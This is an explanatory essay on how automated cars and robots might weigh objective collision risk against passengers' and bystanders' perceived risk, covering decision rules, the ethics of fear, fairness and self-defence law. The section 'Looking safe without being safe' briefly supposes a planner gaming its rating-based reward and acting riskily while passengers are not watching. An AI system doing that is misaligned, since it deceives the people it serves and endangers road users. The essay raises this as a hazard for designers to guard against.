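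Parallel hardware makes such simplification unnecessary. The 5,000 calculations don't depend on one another, so 140 processors could in theory finish them in one cycle. But the result is complete only when the slowest processor finishes. If the software goes ahead without the late results, it ignores some road users or paths more or less at random. The extra processors also use power, which is a serious problem for a small drone.

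A fast learned approximation is probably the most practical choice. The neural network that He and colleagues trained in 2025 needs about a million multiplications per prediction, so 5,000 predictions need about 5 billion. A chip that performs a trillion per second would finish in 5 milliseconds. The network's average error is about half a point on events similar to those in training, and possibly much more on others. It also returns a number for any input, however unusual. Half of its inputs are averages over the past 5 seconds, which a car can't calculate properly for a vehicle it detected a moment ago.

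Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *CRA* that large language and vision models can be too slow for the loop that checks a robot's commands. Such a model may be useful for rating traffic scenes during development, but it is unsuitable for deciding whether to brake.

### How late the body's signals arrive

A car could also watch the passenger for signs of fear, but some come late. In a 2025 study, He and colleagues matched heart rate and pupil size to the inferred perceived-risk curves, allowing shifts of up to 3 seconds for both.

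| Signal | Median timing, nine events | Distance at 25 m/s | Timing in the events where the match was better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil size | 0.4 s before perceived risk | 10 m | 0.4 s before, 0.1 s before, at the same time, 1.1 s after |
| Heart rate | 2.5 s after perceived risk | 62.5 m | 1.1 s before, at the same time, at the same time |

In the motorway example, a car that didn't brake would hit the vehicle ahead after 2 seconds. If it waited for a heart-rate signal with the median delay, it would crash before the signal came.

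However, the medians are much less reliable than they look. Heart rate matched the inferred curve better than chance in only three events, and it did not lag behind perceived risk in any of them, so the 2.5-second delay comes from the events in which the match could be a coincidence. In three of those, the best match was at the 3-second limit of the search and the correlation was 0.36 or lower, so the real delay may be longer, or there may be no relationship. The pupil's lead almost disappears in the four events with a clear match. The shape of the inferred curves also comes from people pressing a sensor, so part of any lead may be the time they take to press it.

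Heart rate would be a slow source of information even if the heart reacted instantly. At 70 beats a minute, a new beat arrives every 0.86 seconds, and the car travels 21 m between beats.

A planner has to know how a passenger would react to a manoeuvre before the car carries it out, and no sensor can measure that. The car therefore has to predict her reaction from the gap and the speeds, and can use her body's signals afterwards to correct the prediction. If her heart rate jumps after a merge that the model rated 2, the software can start from a higher value next time. However, it has to match the jump to the right moment. If a lorry passes 2.5 seconds after the merge, software that matches her heart rate with the current scene will attribute the jump to the lorry instead of the merge.

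### How perceived risk changes during an event

A passenger may stay frightened after the danger has passed. In most of the 105 scripted motorway events in the 2025 study, inferred perceived risk rose around the time of the manoeuvre and fell more slowly than it rose. This finding partly reflects the method, because He and colleagues assumed a fast rise and slow fade when they inferred the curves. The pattern is still plausible, since few people relax as soon as the car ahead stops braking.

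Physical danger can end much faster than a passenger's fear. *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (2026) describes a combined score that peaks near the moment of a collision and drops rapidly as the vehicles separate. A car that used such a score to estimate a passenger's mood would rate her as calm again almost at once.

One simple way to give the estimate a memory is to let it rise immediately but fade gradually:

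new estimate = the larger of m and (old estimate × e^(−0.1/τ))

where m is the model's prediction for the current moment, 0.1 is the length of the cycle in seconds and τ sets how slowly the estimate fades. If τ is 5 seconds, a rating of 5 falls to 3.0 after 2.5 seconds, even if the current gap alone would justify a 1. A second vehicle that merges at that moment meets a passenger who is already uneasy. The 5 seconds is an assumption, and a designer would have to fit it to ratings.

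The neural network shifts towards signs of conflict as perceived risk rises, and back towards distance and speed as that risk falls. Within a single event, at the same level of perceived risk, the two shifts were typically 13 and 10 percentage points. A formula with fixed weights, such as the regression, can't reproduce them.

The shift from rising to falling is harder to detect in a moving car than in recorded data. He and colleagues identified the phases from a smoothed curve by comparing values on both sides of each moment. A moving car doesn't have the later value yet, so it will recognise the shift only after a short delay.

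A short fright and a longer strain can earn the same rating, and the type of event affects which of the two a rating is likely to mean. Among clips of the merge-and-brake type rated about 4, the inferred average over the six seconds was typically 1.97. Where a vehicle moved in from the next lane, clips with the same rating had an average of 3.30. He and colleagues measured how concentrated the perceived risk was with an index:

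F = (average)² ÷ (average of the squares)

F is calculated after subtracting the clip's lowest perceived risk from every value. If perceived risk is 4 points above its lowest value for two of the six seconds and at its lowest for the other four, the average is 1.33 and the average of the squares is 5.33. Dividing the square of the average by the average of the squares gives F = 0.33. A clip with constant perceived risk gets F = 1 by definition. Excluding constant clips, the median F was 0.49 when a vehicle merged and braked and 0.64 when one moved in from the next lane.

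A car that records only peaks would miss the strain of following a lorry too closely for ten minutes. It could easily keep a running total as well by adding up the estimates from each cycle. How well the figures above apply outside scripted motorway events is unknown. City streets often have several hazards at once, and perceived risk from one may not have faded before the next begins.

### When the car's reaction changes the danger

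So far the passenger has only watched, but what the car does affects what people perceive and do, and their actions change the objective risk the car has just calculated. Suppose that in the motorway example another car follows 25 m behind at the same speed. Its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes at 7 m/s². The automated car can brake at its maximum of 7 m/s², or at 5 m/s² to match the vehicle ahead.

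| Braking by the automated car | Smallest gap ahead | What happens behind | Predicted rating (man, ten years' licence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s² | 9.2 m | The car behind hits it at a closing speed of 10.5 m/s | 4.5 |
| 5 m/s² | 2.5 m | The car behind stops about 5 m short | 7.7 |

Gentler braking avoids both collisions, but the passenger sees the vehicle ahead come within 2.5 m. If this frightens him into stamping on the brake one second after the car begins to slow down, the car stops in a shorter distance and the vehicle behind hits it.

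The software can include such reactions in its estimate:

P(collision) = sum over possible reactions of P(reaction) × P(collision given that reaction)

If there is a 10% chance that he will brake this way, the gentler option carries a 10% risk of a collision from behind. That is much better than braking at 7 m/s², which makes that collision certain, but it isn't safe. A car that warns him early or starts to slow as soon as the other vehicle drifts towards the lane might reduce the risk.

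P(reaction) is hard to estimate. The online viewers in the 2025 study couldn't intervene, so their ratings don't show how people react. A car on the road could record real reactions, but its own caution would distort the data. If it slows down whenever a passenger seems worried, the data will rarely show what she would have done otherwise.

People outside the car also react to it, so both sides may keep changing their plans. For example, a car slows for a pedestrian at the kerb, and she waits to see what it will do. The software then predicts that she won't cross, and the car speeds up just as she steps out. Calculating faster doesn't solve this, because the car just changes plans more often. A common solution is to keep to the chosen action unless a new one is clearly better. A car that has begun to yield should normally continue to yield, but it must still be able to abandon a plan that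 has become dangerous.

### Smoothing and false alarms

Estimates also jump about when nothing on the road has changed, because every measurement contains some error. The usual answer is to move only part of the way towards each new measurement:

new value = old value + k × (measurement − old value)

With k = 0.2, the estimate reflects 89% of a sudden change after ten cycles. This keeps the estimate steady, but ten cycles take one second, during which the car travels 25 m.

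False alarms require the same compromise. Suppose the software wrongly reports hard braking in 1 of every 1,000 readings. At ten readings a second, that is 36 false alarms an hour, each of which could frighten the passenger and surprise the driver behind. If the software waits for two reports in a row and the errors are independent, false alarms fall to about one every 28 hours. But waiting for the second report adds a 0.1-second delay, which raises the collision probability in the motorway example from 1.4% to 2.3%. The reduction in false alarms will probably be smaller than this, since a reflection that causes one false report is likely to cause another a tenth of a second later.

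It makes sense to let an estimate of danger rise after one or two readings but fall only after many. The car could also brake lightly at the first report and fully at the second, so that a single false alarm causes only light braking.

Confidence in a detection doesn't always grow as a car gets closer to the object. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports a simulated drive on a rainy night, with a parked ambulance blocking part of the view, in which confidence rose and then dropped. Software that deletes any object below a fixed confidence could lose track of a person it had already detected. It would be safer to keep the person in the predictions for a few seconds and widen the area where they might be over those seconds.

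Software can use the weather to predict when its detections are about to become less reliable. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) combines live observations of the surroundings with the detector's uncertainty in a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link. The network gives the detector's expected performance and how much that performance might vary. The paper demonstrates the method on object detection for automated parking. It could help a car distinguish an empty street from one where its camera can't see much.

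### When an estimate is missing or too uncertain

A missing estimate must not count as zero risk. Zheng and colleagues show one way to avoid this with a robot that delivers meals in a simulated restaurant. Their software scores each object or person from 0 to 1 on four kinds of risk: moving, falling, being sharp and being hot. If it has no usable evidence for one of these, it uses a default of 0.25. Otherwise it adjusts the score according to its confidence:

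adjusted score = score + (1 − confidence) × (0.25 − score)

It makes this adjustment only if the score is below 0.25. A score of 0.05 with a confidence of 0.4 becomes 0.17, while a score of 0.6 stays the same at any confidence level. The adjustment therefore discounts uncertain evidence only when that evidence suggests safety.

The software then combines the four scores by subtracting the product of their complements from 1, so an object it has no information about gets 1 − 0.75⁴ = 0.68. This is cautious, but it can rank risks in the wrong order. An object known to score 0.5 for heat and 0 for everything else gets only 0.5, so the robot might stay farther from an unidentified cardboard box than from a hot pan.

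An old estimate is often better than a default value. If the camera loses sight of a stationary object but the laser scanner still recognises it, Zheng and colleagues' software reuses its earlier estimates of the object's weight and sharpness. Confidence in these estimates falls with time, and the software discards them when they expire. Anything the scanner detects but the camera can't identify stays on the map as an obstacle, so the robot still avoids it. Zheng and colleagues tested this only in simulation.

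The simulated cruise control by Miao and colleagues is stricter, acting on the most dangerous situation consistent with the camera reading. On test data, its set of possible situations contained the true one 91.2% of the time. At ten readings a second, the remaining 8.8% would be nearly one miss per second if spread evenly. The method also assumes that an action safe in a riskier situation is also safe in a less risky one. This assumption fails when another car follows closely, because braking hard for a vehicle that isn't there can cause a rear-end collision.

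If the perceived-risk estimate is missing, the car can use its last value for a short time and then the average rating for similar merges, perhaps with a point added for nervous passengers. This loses less accuracy than it might seem, because the formulas are already off by more than 2 points for individuals. The 2025 network has a second output that estimates its uncertainty, which could help identify unreliable predictions. He and colleagues did not analyse this output, so a designer would have to check that it is large when the prediction is wrong.

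Losing the estimate of objective risk is far more serious, and the car should then switch to the fallback path from the previous cycle. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* says that the monitor that triggers the switch has to act before the safety margin runs out, allowing for delays in sensing, computing and braking. From 25 m/s, stopping at 7 m/s² takes 3.6 seconds and 45 m, so the software must already have checked at least that stretch of road. The right fallback depends on the machine. A robot arm can usually freeze, but if it is pressing someone's hand against a table, it has to let go. A drone can't switch off its motors above a crowd, so it must constantly track where it could land.

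## Deciding what to do when the two estimates disagree

A car may calculate that a merge is almost harmless but predict that it will frighten the passenger. It then has to decide how much time to give up to keep her calm. On an icy bridge, she may be calm even though the risk of harm is high, and the car should slow down anyway. Designers need to choose a decision rule in advance because the planner has only about a tenth of a second to apply it.

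### Three decision rules

The weighted rule adds the two estimates together:

cost = expected harm + w × perceived risk + cost of lost time

where w is how much one point on the rating scale counts. The planner picks the plan with the lowest cost. This is easy to program, because planners already add up costs in this way, and it makes the trade-off explicit.

However, the rule lets a car endanger one person to make another feel safer. In the case with another car 25 m behind, braking at 7 m/s² keeps the predicted rating at 4.5, while braking at 5 m/s² raises it to 7.7. Suppose the driver behind is usually alert enough to stop, so hard braking creates only a small chance of a crash at the same closing speed of 10.5 m/s. If one rating point counts as a thousandth of a minor injury, and such a crash gives each driver a 20% chance of a minor injury on top of the risk of death, the rule accepts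 up to a 1 in 280 chance of that crash to save the 3.2 points, even though the driver behind could be hurt and gains nothing from the lower rating.

The limit-first rule rejects every plan whose objective risk is above a set limit, then chooses the remaining plan with the lowest perceived risk. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner with a similar structure, though it doesn't estimate perceived risk. The planner discards any path above a "maximum acceptable risk" as long as a safer one exists. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the limit, for example, the car stays behind. Among the remaining paths, it minimises a sum of penalties for risk, discomfort and travel time. If no path meets the requirements, it chooses by risk alone. A designer could add perceived risk to the discomfort penalty, which currently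 covers acceleration and how abruptly it changes.

Under this rule, the car may not exceed the limit, however calm people would feel. But someone has to choose the limit, and a limit of zero would leave the car unable to move, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. A planner that ignores objective risk below the limit will also make some poor choices. With a limit of 10 in a million, it would choose a plan with a risk of 9 in a million over one with a risk of 1 in a million if the riskier plan's predicted rating were a tenth of a point lower. Geisslinger and colleagues avoid this by keeping risk in the sum. This requires weights again, but they now affect only choices among plans below the limit. A limit on each manoeuvre also allows far more risk over a year. For someone who merges 500 times a year, a risk of 10 in a million each time adds up to 0.5%.

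Under the behaviour-only rule, the planner uses perceived risk to predict whether a person will brake, swerve or step back, and counts only the effect of that reaction on objective risk. The designer therefore doesn't have to decide how much weight to give fear relative to injury. The rule works worst for people who can't react, such as a terrified passenger in a driverless taxi without pedals, whose fear counts for nothing. It could even favour intimidation, because a delivery robot that rushes at people may hit fewer of them if they jump out of its way.

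### The rules applied to the merge

Suppose the automated car detects the other vehicle drifting towards its lane and slows down early, so that the gap at the merge is 20 m instead of 10 m. Dropping back by 10 m at 25 m/s delays the car by 0.4 seconds. If the vehicle ahead then brakes hard, the collision probability is 0.2% instead of 1.4%, and the predicted rating for the man with ten years' experience is 2.7 instead of 4.5.

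With average grip, the extra gap is worth the delay even if we give fear no weight. If collisions are as severe as before, each driver's expected harm per merge falls by about 7 billionths of a death. If a death counts as much as 650,000 hours of lost time, the 0.4-second delay is equivalent to 0.17 billionths of a death, about a fortieth of the benefit to one driver.

With good grip, a collision is extremely unlikely at either gap. The extra 10 m lowers the rating but barely improves safety, and the rules start to lead to different decisions.

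| Rule | Average grip | Good grip |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted | 20 m | 20 m only if the passenger's calm is worth the delay |
| Limit first | 20 m | 20 m, or more if lost time doesn't count |
| Behaviour only | 20 m | 10 m, unless the passenger's reaction could cause a crash |

For the weighted rule, the regression from the simulator experiment makes it possible to work out the best gap. The rating falls by 2.473 × ln(g) as the gap g grows, and each extra metre costs 1/25 of a second. If one rating point is worth c seconds, the best gap is the one at which another metre costs as much as it saves:

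1/25 = 2.473c / g, so g = 62c

A gap of 10 m is best if a point is worth 0.16 seconds, and 20 m is best if it is worth 0.32 seconds. The ratings don't show which value is right, because the raters never had to choose between a calmer ride and a quicker one. A carmaker could find out by offering passengers that choice.

If the limit-first rule considers only perceived risk below the limit, the car will keep dropping back, because a 40 m gap feels safer than a 20 m one, and 80 m safer still. Other drivers would then pull into the gap and create new merges. The second stage therefore has to count lost time too, as it does for Geisslinger and colleagues.

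The behaviour-only rule favours the wider gap if another car is following closely and there is a 10% chance that the passenger stamps on the brake, but not if the passenger has no brake pedal. Any planner should include people's reactions in its estimate of collision risk, but this rule is hard to defend on its own because it treats the two passengers differently even though they could be equally frightened.

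The best of these options seems to be to set a limit on objective risk, then weigh the remaining risk, fear and time against each other. Nobody knows the right value of w, and the limit restricts the damage a wrong value can do.

### Should fear count if the danger is small?

Giving w any value above zero assumes that a passenger's fear deserves some weight even when she is in little danger. Slovic defended that view in his 1987 article, writing that laypeople's idea of risk is richer than experts' and reflects legitimate concerns that estimates of deaths leave out, including whether people can control a risk and whether it could cause a catastrophe.

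The legal scholar Cass Sunstein disagreed in *The Laws of Fear* (2002), a review of Slovic's collected papers. He argued that much of what looks like a richer set of values is error. People think a danger is likely if examples come easily to mind, and they tend to neglect probability when the outcome is vivid. A government that follows these fears will spend its money on small dangers and leave larger ones alone. Sunstein accepts that fear is a real harm, whatever causes it, but he would first try to reduce it with information.

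Slovic, Dan Kahan and others replied in *Fear of Democracy* (2006) that people's fears follow their cultural outlook, such as how much they value individual freedom or equality. They concluded that experts who treat those fears as mistakes are overruling citizens' values. In *Misfearing* (2006), Sunstein answered that culture often shapes fears by distorting people's factual beliefs. He thought a democracy should respond to its citizens' values but hesitate before acting on their factual errors.

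In the merge on good grip, part of the passenger's fear rests on a factual mistake, because she doesn't know how well the tyres grip. A display could correct that. She may also dislike having no control, which is a value. A designer could tell passengers about the grip, collect ratings again and give weight only to the fear that remains. But some of that fear may reflect neither a value nor a false belief, since Loewenstein and colleagues' review suggests that people can feel afraid even when they know they are safe.

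Slovic's argument is strongest for decisions that a society makes slowly, such as whether to allow driverless cars near schools. It is less convincing for a passenger who flinches at brake lights, because a flinch is weak evidence of what she values. The best reason to count her fear is that being frightened is unpleasant, a reason Sunstein accepts.

### Whose attitude to risk should a machine adopt?

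Two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about what to do, because one of them is more cautious. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Thoma imagines a self-driving car approaching a person who is stumbling at the roadside, while another car comes up from behind in the next lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing the person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills both people in the other car. The self-driving car's passenger is safe either way.

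The expected number of deaths is 0.003 if the car stays in its lane and 0.002 if it changes lanes. A risk-neutral car, which compares only these averages, changes lanes. Thoma thinks many people would stay to rule out killing two people, even if they had time to reflect. She considers that choice neither irrational nor immoral.

Staying in the lane looks much worse to someone who sets the policy for a whole fleet. Over 100,000 such cases, always staying would kill about 300 people, while always changing lanes would kill about 200, with only a 0.7% chance of more than 250 deaths. Thoma therefore argues that designers must decide whom the car acts for. If it acts for its user, it should be able to match her caution, perhaps through a setting she can change. If it acts for the manufacturer or a regulator who represents society, it should be risk-neutral.

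Thoma finds serious drawbacks to both personal risk settings and risk-neutral cars. Personal settings allow for reasonable differences in how people view risk, but they will almost certainly lead to more deaths overall. Risk-neutral cars will do things that their owners find reckless, and a few companies or regulators will control decisions that millions of drivers used to make. She also doesn't think we can avoid the choice by saying that the car acts on everyone's behalf. It would be unfair, for example, to blame users for a decision that makes sense only across a whole fleet.

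The user's claim seems weak in the lane-change case, because only other people's lives are at stake. It is much stronger when she gives up some of her own time to feel calmer. A car could offer a "relaxed" setting that leaves a 20 m gap at merges on good roads, as long as no setting can raise the risk to other people above a fixed limit.

### Why fewer deaths on average may not be enough

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, objects to judging these cars by a single average. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he asks readers to imagine that every car in the United States becomes autonomous and annual road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children on school crossings, hit by speeding cars that have just run a red light. He expects the public to reject this outcome and thinks they would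 be right to.

Nobody expects that outcome, but it shows that the distribution of harm matters as well as the total. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites a milder version from another researcher, in which a vehicle kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Koopman and Widen also point out that an average can hide the source of an improvement. Suppose automated cars have 10% fewer deaths than the average car only because they all have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. Turning on the computer driver might then make the same car more dangerous. In one analysis they cite, early adopters of an automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than with it off.

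Koopman wants a vehicle to meet several separate requirements. For instance, it should cause no more harm overall than comparable human-driven cars, should not shift risk onto an identifiable group, and should not break traffic rules without good reason. Once a vehicle meets all the requirements, he sees no reason to hold it back until it is perfect. A designer could instead respond by giving some deaths more weight than others, but Koopman rejects this because any single weighted score lets good results for one group make up for bad results for another.

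This is essentially the limit-first rule with several limits, and it has the same gaps. Setting each limit still involves trade-offs, though they are less visible than weights. The requirements also apply to a fleet over months or years. A planner can't check in a tenth of a second whether the car's next movement shifts risk onto cyclists as a group, so someone has to translate the requirement into a limit on how closely the car may pass each cyclist.

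Koopman and Widen also give a reason to doubt Thoma's fleet-wide calculation, which treats the 100,000 cases as independent. If every car runs the same software, a faulty update can affect all of them at once. Suppose the software misjudges the speed of cars in the next lane, and the chance of a fatal crash when changing lanes is really 0.3%. Always changing lanes would then kill about 600 people, twice as many as always staying. So a regulator has some reason to be cautious even when deciding for a large fleet.

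### Passengers, pedestrians and following drivers

The wider gap that calms the passenger can worry the driver behind. If she is 25 m back and doesn't slow down when the automated car drops back by 10 m, her gap shrinks to 15 m. The regression describes people supervising an automated car, but if it held for her too, her rating would rise by about 1.3 points while the passenger's fell by about 1.8. A planner that models only the passenger would leave out the rise in her rating.

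Tolksdorf and colleagues give another example in their 2026 paper on ethics. A car passes through a slower vehicle's blind spot as it overtakes, then cuts in ahead. The overtaking car has planned the manoeuvre, which may be safe, but the people in the slower vehicle see a car suddenly appear in front of them.

People outside the car arguably deserve at least as much weight as its passengers, because only the passengers chose the ride and benefit from it. But carmakers sell cars to the people who ride in them, and Geisslinger and colleagues warn that this gives carmakers an incentive to protect passengers even if that puts others at greater risk.

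Their planner tries to prevent this by combining four principles. It lowers the average risk to all road users, reduces the differences between their risks, and tries to limit the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. It also gives less weight to the risk of someone who created the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule.

An example shows how the first two interact. In plan A, the passenger's risk is 1 and a pedestrian's is 7. In plan B, both have a risk of 5.

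| Plan | Average | Difference | Average + 0.5 × difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1 and 7) | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| B (5 and 5) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Plan A has the lower average, but with this weight on equality the planner chooses B, which seems fair because it makes the pedestrian safer. However, a plan in which both people had a risk of 7 would score 7, the same as plan A, although it is worse for the passenger and no better for the pedestrian. With any larger weight on equality, the average and equality terms together would favour raising the passenger's risk for nobody's benefit. Designers therefore have to keep that weight low or add a rule against such plans.

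According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, critics have also complained that some of the four principles can conflict. Their own objection is that the planner uses only the car's view of each risk. They compared three planners in simulation: an egoistic one that minimises the risk from the car's viewpoint, an altruistic one that minimises the risk from the other road users' viewpoints, and a collective one that minimises the average of the two.

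Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic planner did worst overall because it put the car and its passenger at much greater risk without consistently making others much safer than the collective planner did.

The collective planner also changed its behaviour according to how predictable the car was to others. In one merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap between two vehicles when other road users had little uncertainty about its movements. When they were less certain, it slowed down and merged into a larger gap behind the second vehicle. A considerate driver would adapt in the same way. Doing so can also save time, because the car doesn't have to be equally cautious everywhere.

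Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other road users' uncertainty about the car by hand, at three levels, because models that estimate it are still at an early stage. In each run, all the other road users had the same level of uncertainty. The results show that the viewpoint matters, but a real car would still have to work out whether a particular cyclist has seen it. A planner could also lower these calculated risks and still frighten people.

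The baseline determines whether raising the passenger's risk breaks Koopman's requirement not to shift risk onto an identifiable group. Koopman and Widen cite a European Commission report on ethics, which recommends that no category of road user should face more harm even if the total falls. If the automated car is much safer than an ordinary one, a passenger who accepts 8% more risk than the egoistic planner would give her is still safer than before.

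### Predictions that use sex or experience

With a 10 m gap and average grip, the regression predicts a rating of 5.4 for a woman with a new licence and 4.5 for a man who has held his for ten years. If cars widen the gap to 20 m whenever the prediction is above 5, only hers drops back. This delays her by 0.4 seconds, but if the vehicle ahead then brakes hard, her chance of a collision is 0.2% and his is 1.4%, although he is no less likely to be hurt in one. A limit on objective risk would reduce this unfairness, because it would give both the same minimum protection.

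Leaving out sex would barely reduce the regression's accuracy. If half the passengers were women, its typical error would rise from 2.18 points to about 2.19. The estimated difference between men and women also comes from an experiment with only six women. Leaving sex out has a legal precedent too. In 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that insurers could no longer charge men and women different premiums, even if accident statistics supported the difference.

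Driving experience is harder to dismiss. It plausibly affects how people interpret traffic, and the model predicts a rating 1.5 points lower for someone with 40 years' experience than for a new driver. But an experienced driver can still be nervous as a passenger. Learning from each passenger's own ratings would be fairer than guessing from a group they belong to, and probably more accurate after enough trips.

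Ignoring personal characteristics can be unfair. Geisslinger and colleagues leave age and gender out of their estimate of physical harm, in line with ethics committees' recommendations, so that the car never treats one person's life as worth more than another's. But a bump that bruises a young adult can break an old man's hip, and a model that ignores age will underestimate that risk. A care robot could reasonably use frailty to give someone more room, provided it never uses that information to give anyone less than the standard protection.

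Basing protection on fear is also a problem because people get used to danger. Someone who crosses a busy road every day may rate a close pass as 2 where a visitor would rate it 6. A robot that gives frightened people more room would then pass closest to the people who have had to live with the most traffic.

### Looking safe without being safe

If a carmaker trains its planning software by rewarding it for low predicted ratings, training will favour anything that lowers those ratings, whether or not it makes anyone safer. The regression ignores everything beside and behind the car, so a planner trained on it could keep the space ahead clear by driving very close to a lorry in the next lane. If the reward came from passengers' own ratings, the car might learn to make its riskiest moves while they were looking at their phones.

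Showing messages to pedestrians is an even easier way for a car to look safe. In the virtual-reality experiment by Ye and colleagues, participants found displays that told them to "walk" or "stop" more useful and satisfying than displays that described the car's behaviour, such as "braking". They also acted on the instructions faster. With no displays, they waited an average of 11.7 seconds before crossing. When only the cars in the nearer lane had displays, the average fell to 8.9 seconds with descriptions and 7.6 seconds with instructions.

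A company that judged the displays by these results would choose "walk", but instructions misled pedestrians more often than descriptions did when the car giving way was in the other lane. "Walk" sounds like advice about the whole street, although the car showing it controls only its own movement. The advantage in speed also disappeared when cars in both lanes had displays, and participants waited 13.4 to 15.0 seconds, longer than with no displays.

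Ye and colleagues counted someone as misled if she spent less time looking at the approaching cars and waiting than was normal without the distracting signal. This measures carelessness rather than collisions, so we can't tell from the study how many people such messages would injure.

Designers can reduce the problem by leaving perceived risk out of the reward for displays and messages. They could then test each message in both dangerous and safe situations, and keep it only if it makes people more careful when they should be. People should feel more at risk when they are more at risk, so a warning about ice on the bridge should make the driver feel less safe. It might raise her rating from 1 to 6, but the weighted rule would count those five points against giving the warning. Perceived risk caused by an honest warning should therefore carry no penalty.

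### When a frightened person fights back

If a robot frightens a bystander in the United States, she may be legally allowed to kick it. Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023), in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law*, argue that the usual principles of self-defence cover people who feel threatened by a robot. The person's belief that physical harm is imminent must be reasonable but need not be correct, and her response must be proportionate to the threat. Because a robot is property and has no right to defend itself, even destroying it can be proportionate to a fairly minor threat.

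In one example, a person is walking home alone at night, tired and alert to danger. A delivery robot follows quietly at a constant distance, then speeds up to pass on the left. A planner that considers only collision risk would allow this, because the robot always leaves plenty of room. But to the person, something that was following them silently is now rushing up from behind.

Some attempts to make robots less frightening could backfire in the same way. In another of their examples, a robot tries to stay in the middle of a person's field of view so that she can always see what it is doing. But she is trying to read the numbers on passing buses, and the robot seems to be blocking her way and staring at her. In a third, a legged robot bumps into someone at a blind corner and sits down. Its designers meant this as a harmless safe mode, but the person has no idea what the movement means.

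These cases are hypothetical, and the details of the law vary between states. Zhu and colleagues are roboticists applying general legal principles, so their paper can't show how a court would rule on a broken robot. The argument still helps in choosing a decision rule. Under the behaviour-only rule, a robot that scares people out of its way looks safe until the designer accounts for people who hit back, who may hurt themselves or knock the robot onto someone else.

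The legal test also offers an option between counting every fear and counting only real danger, which is to count a fear if it was reasonable in the circumstances, given what the person knew and had been through. Zhu and colleagues think courts may accept more fears as reasonable while robots are unfamiliar and people have not learned what their movements mean. If so, a robot whose behavior stays the same could become less likely to have force lawfully used against it as people get used to it.
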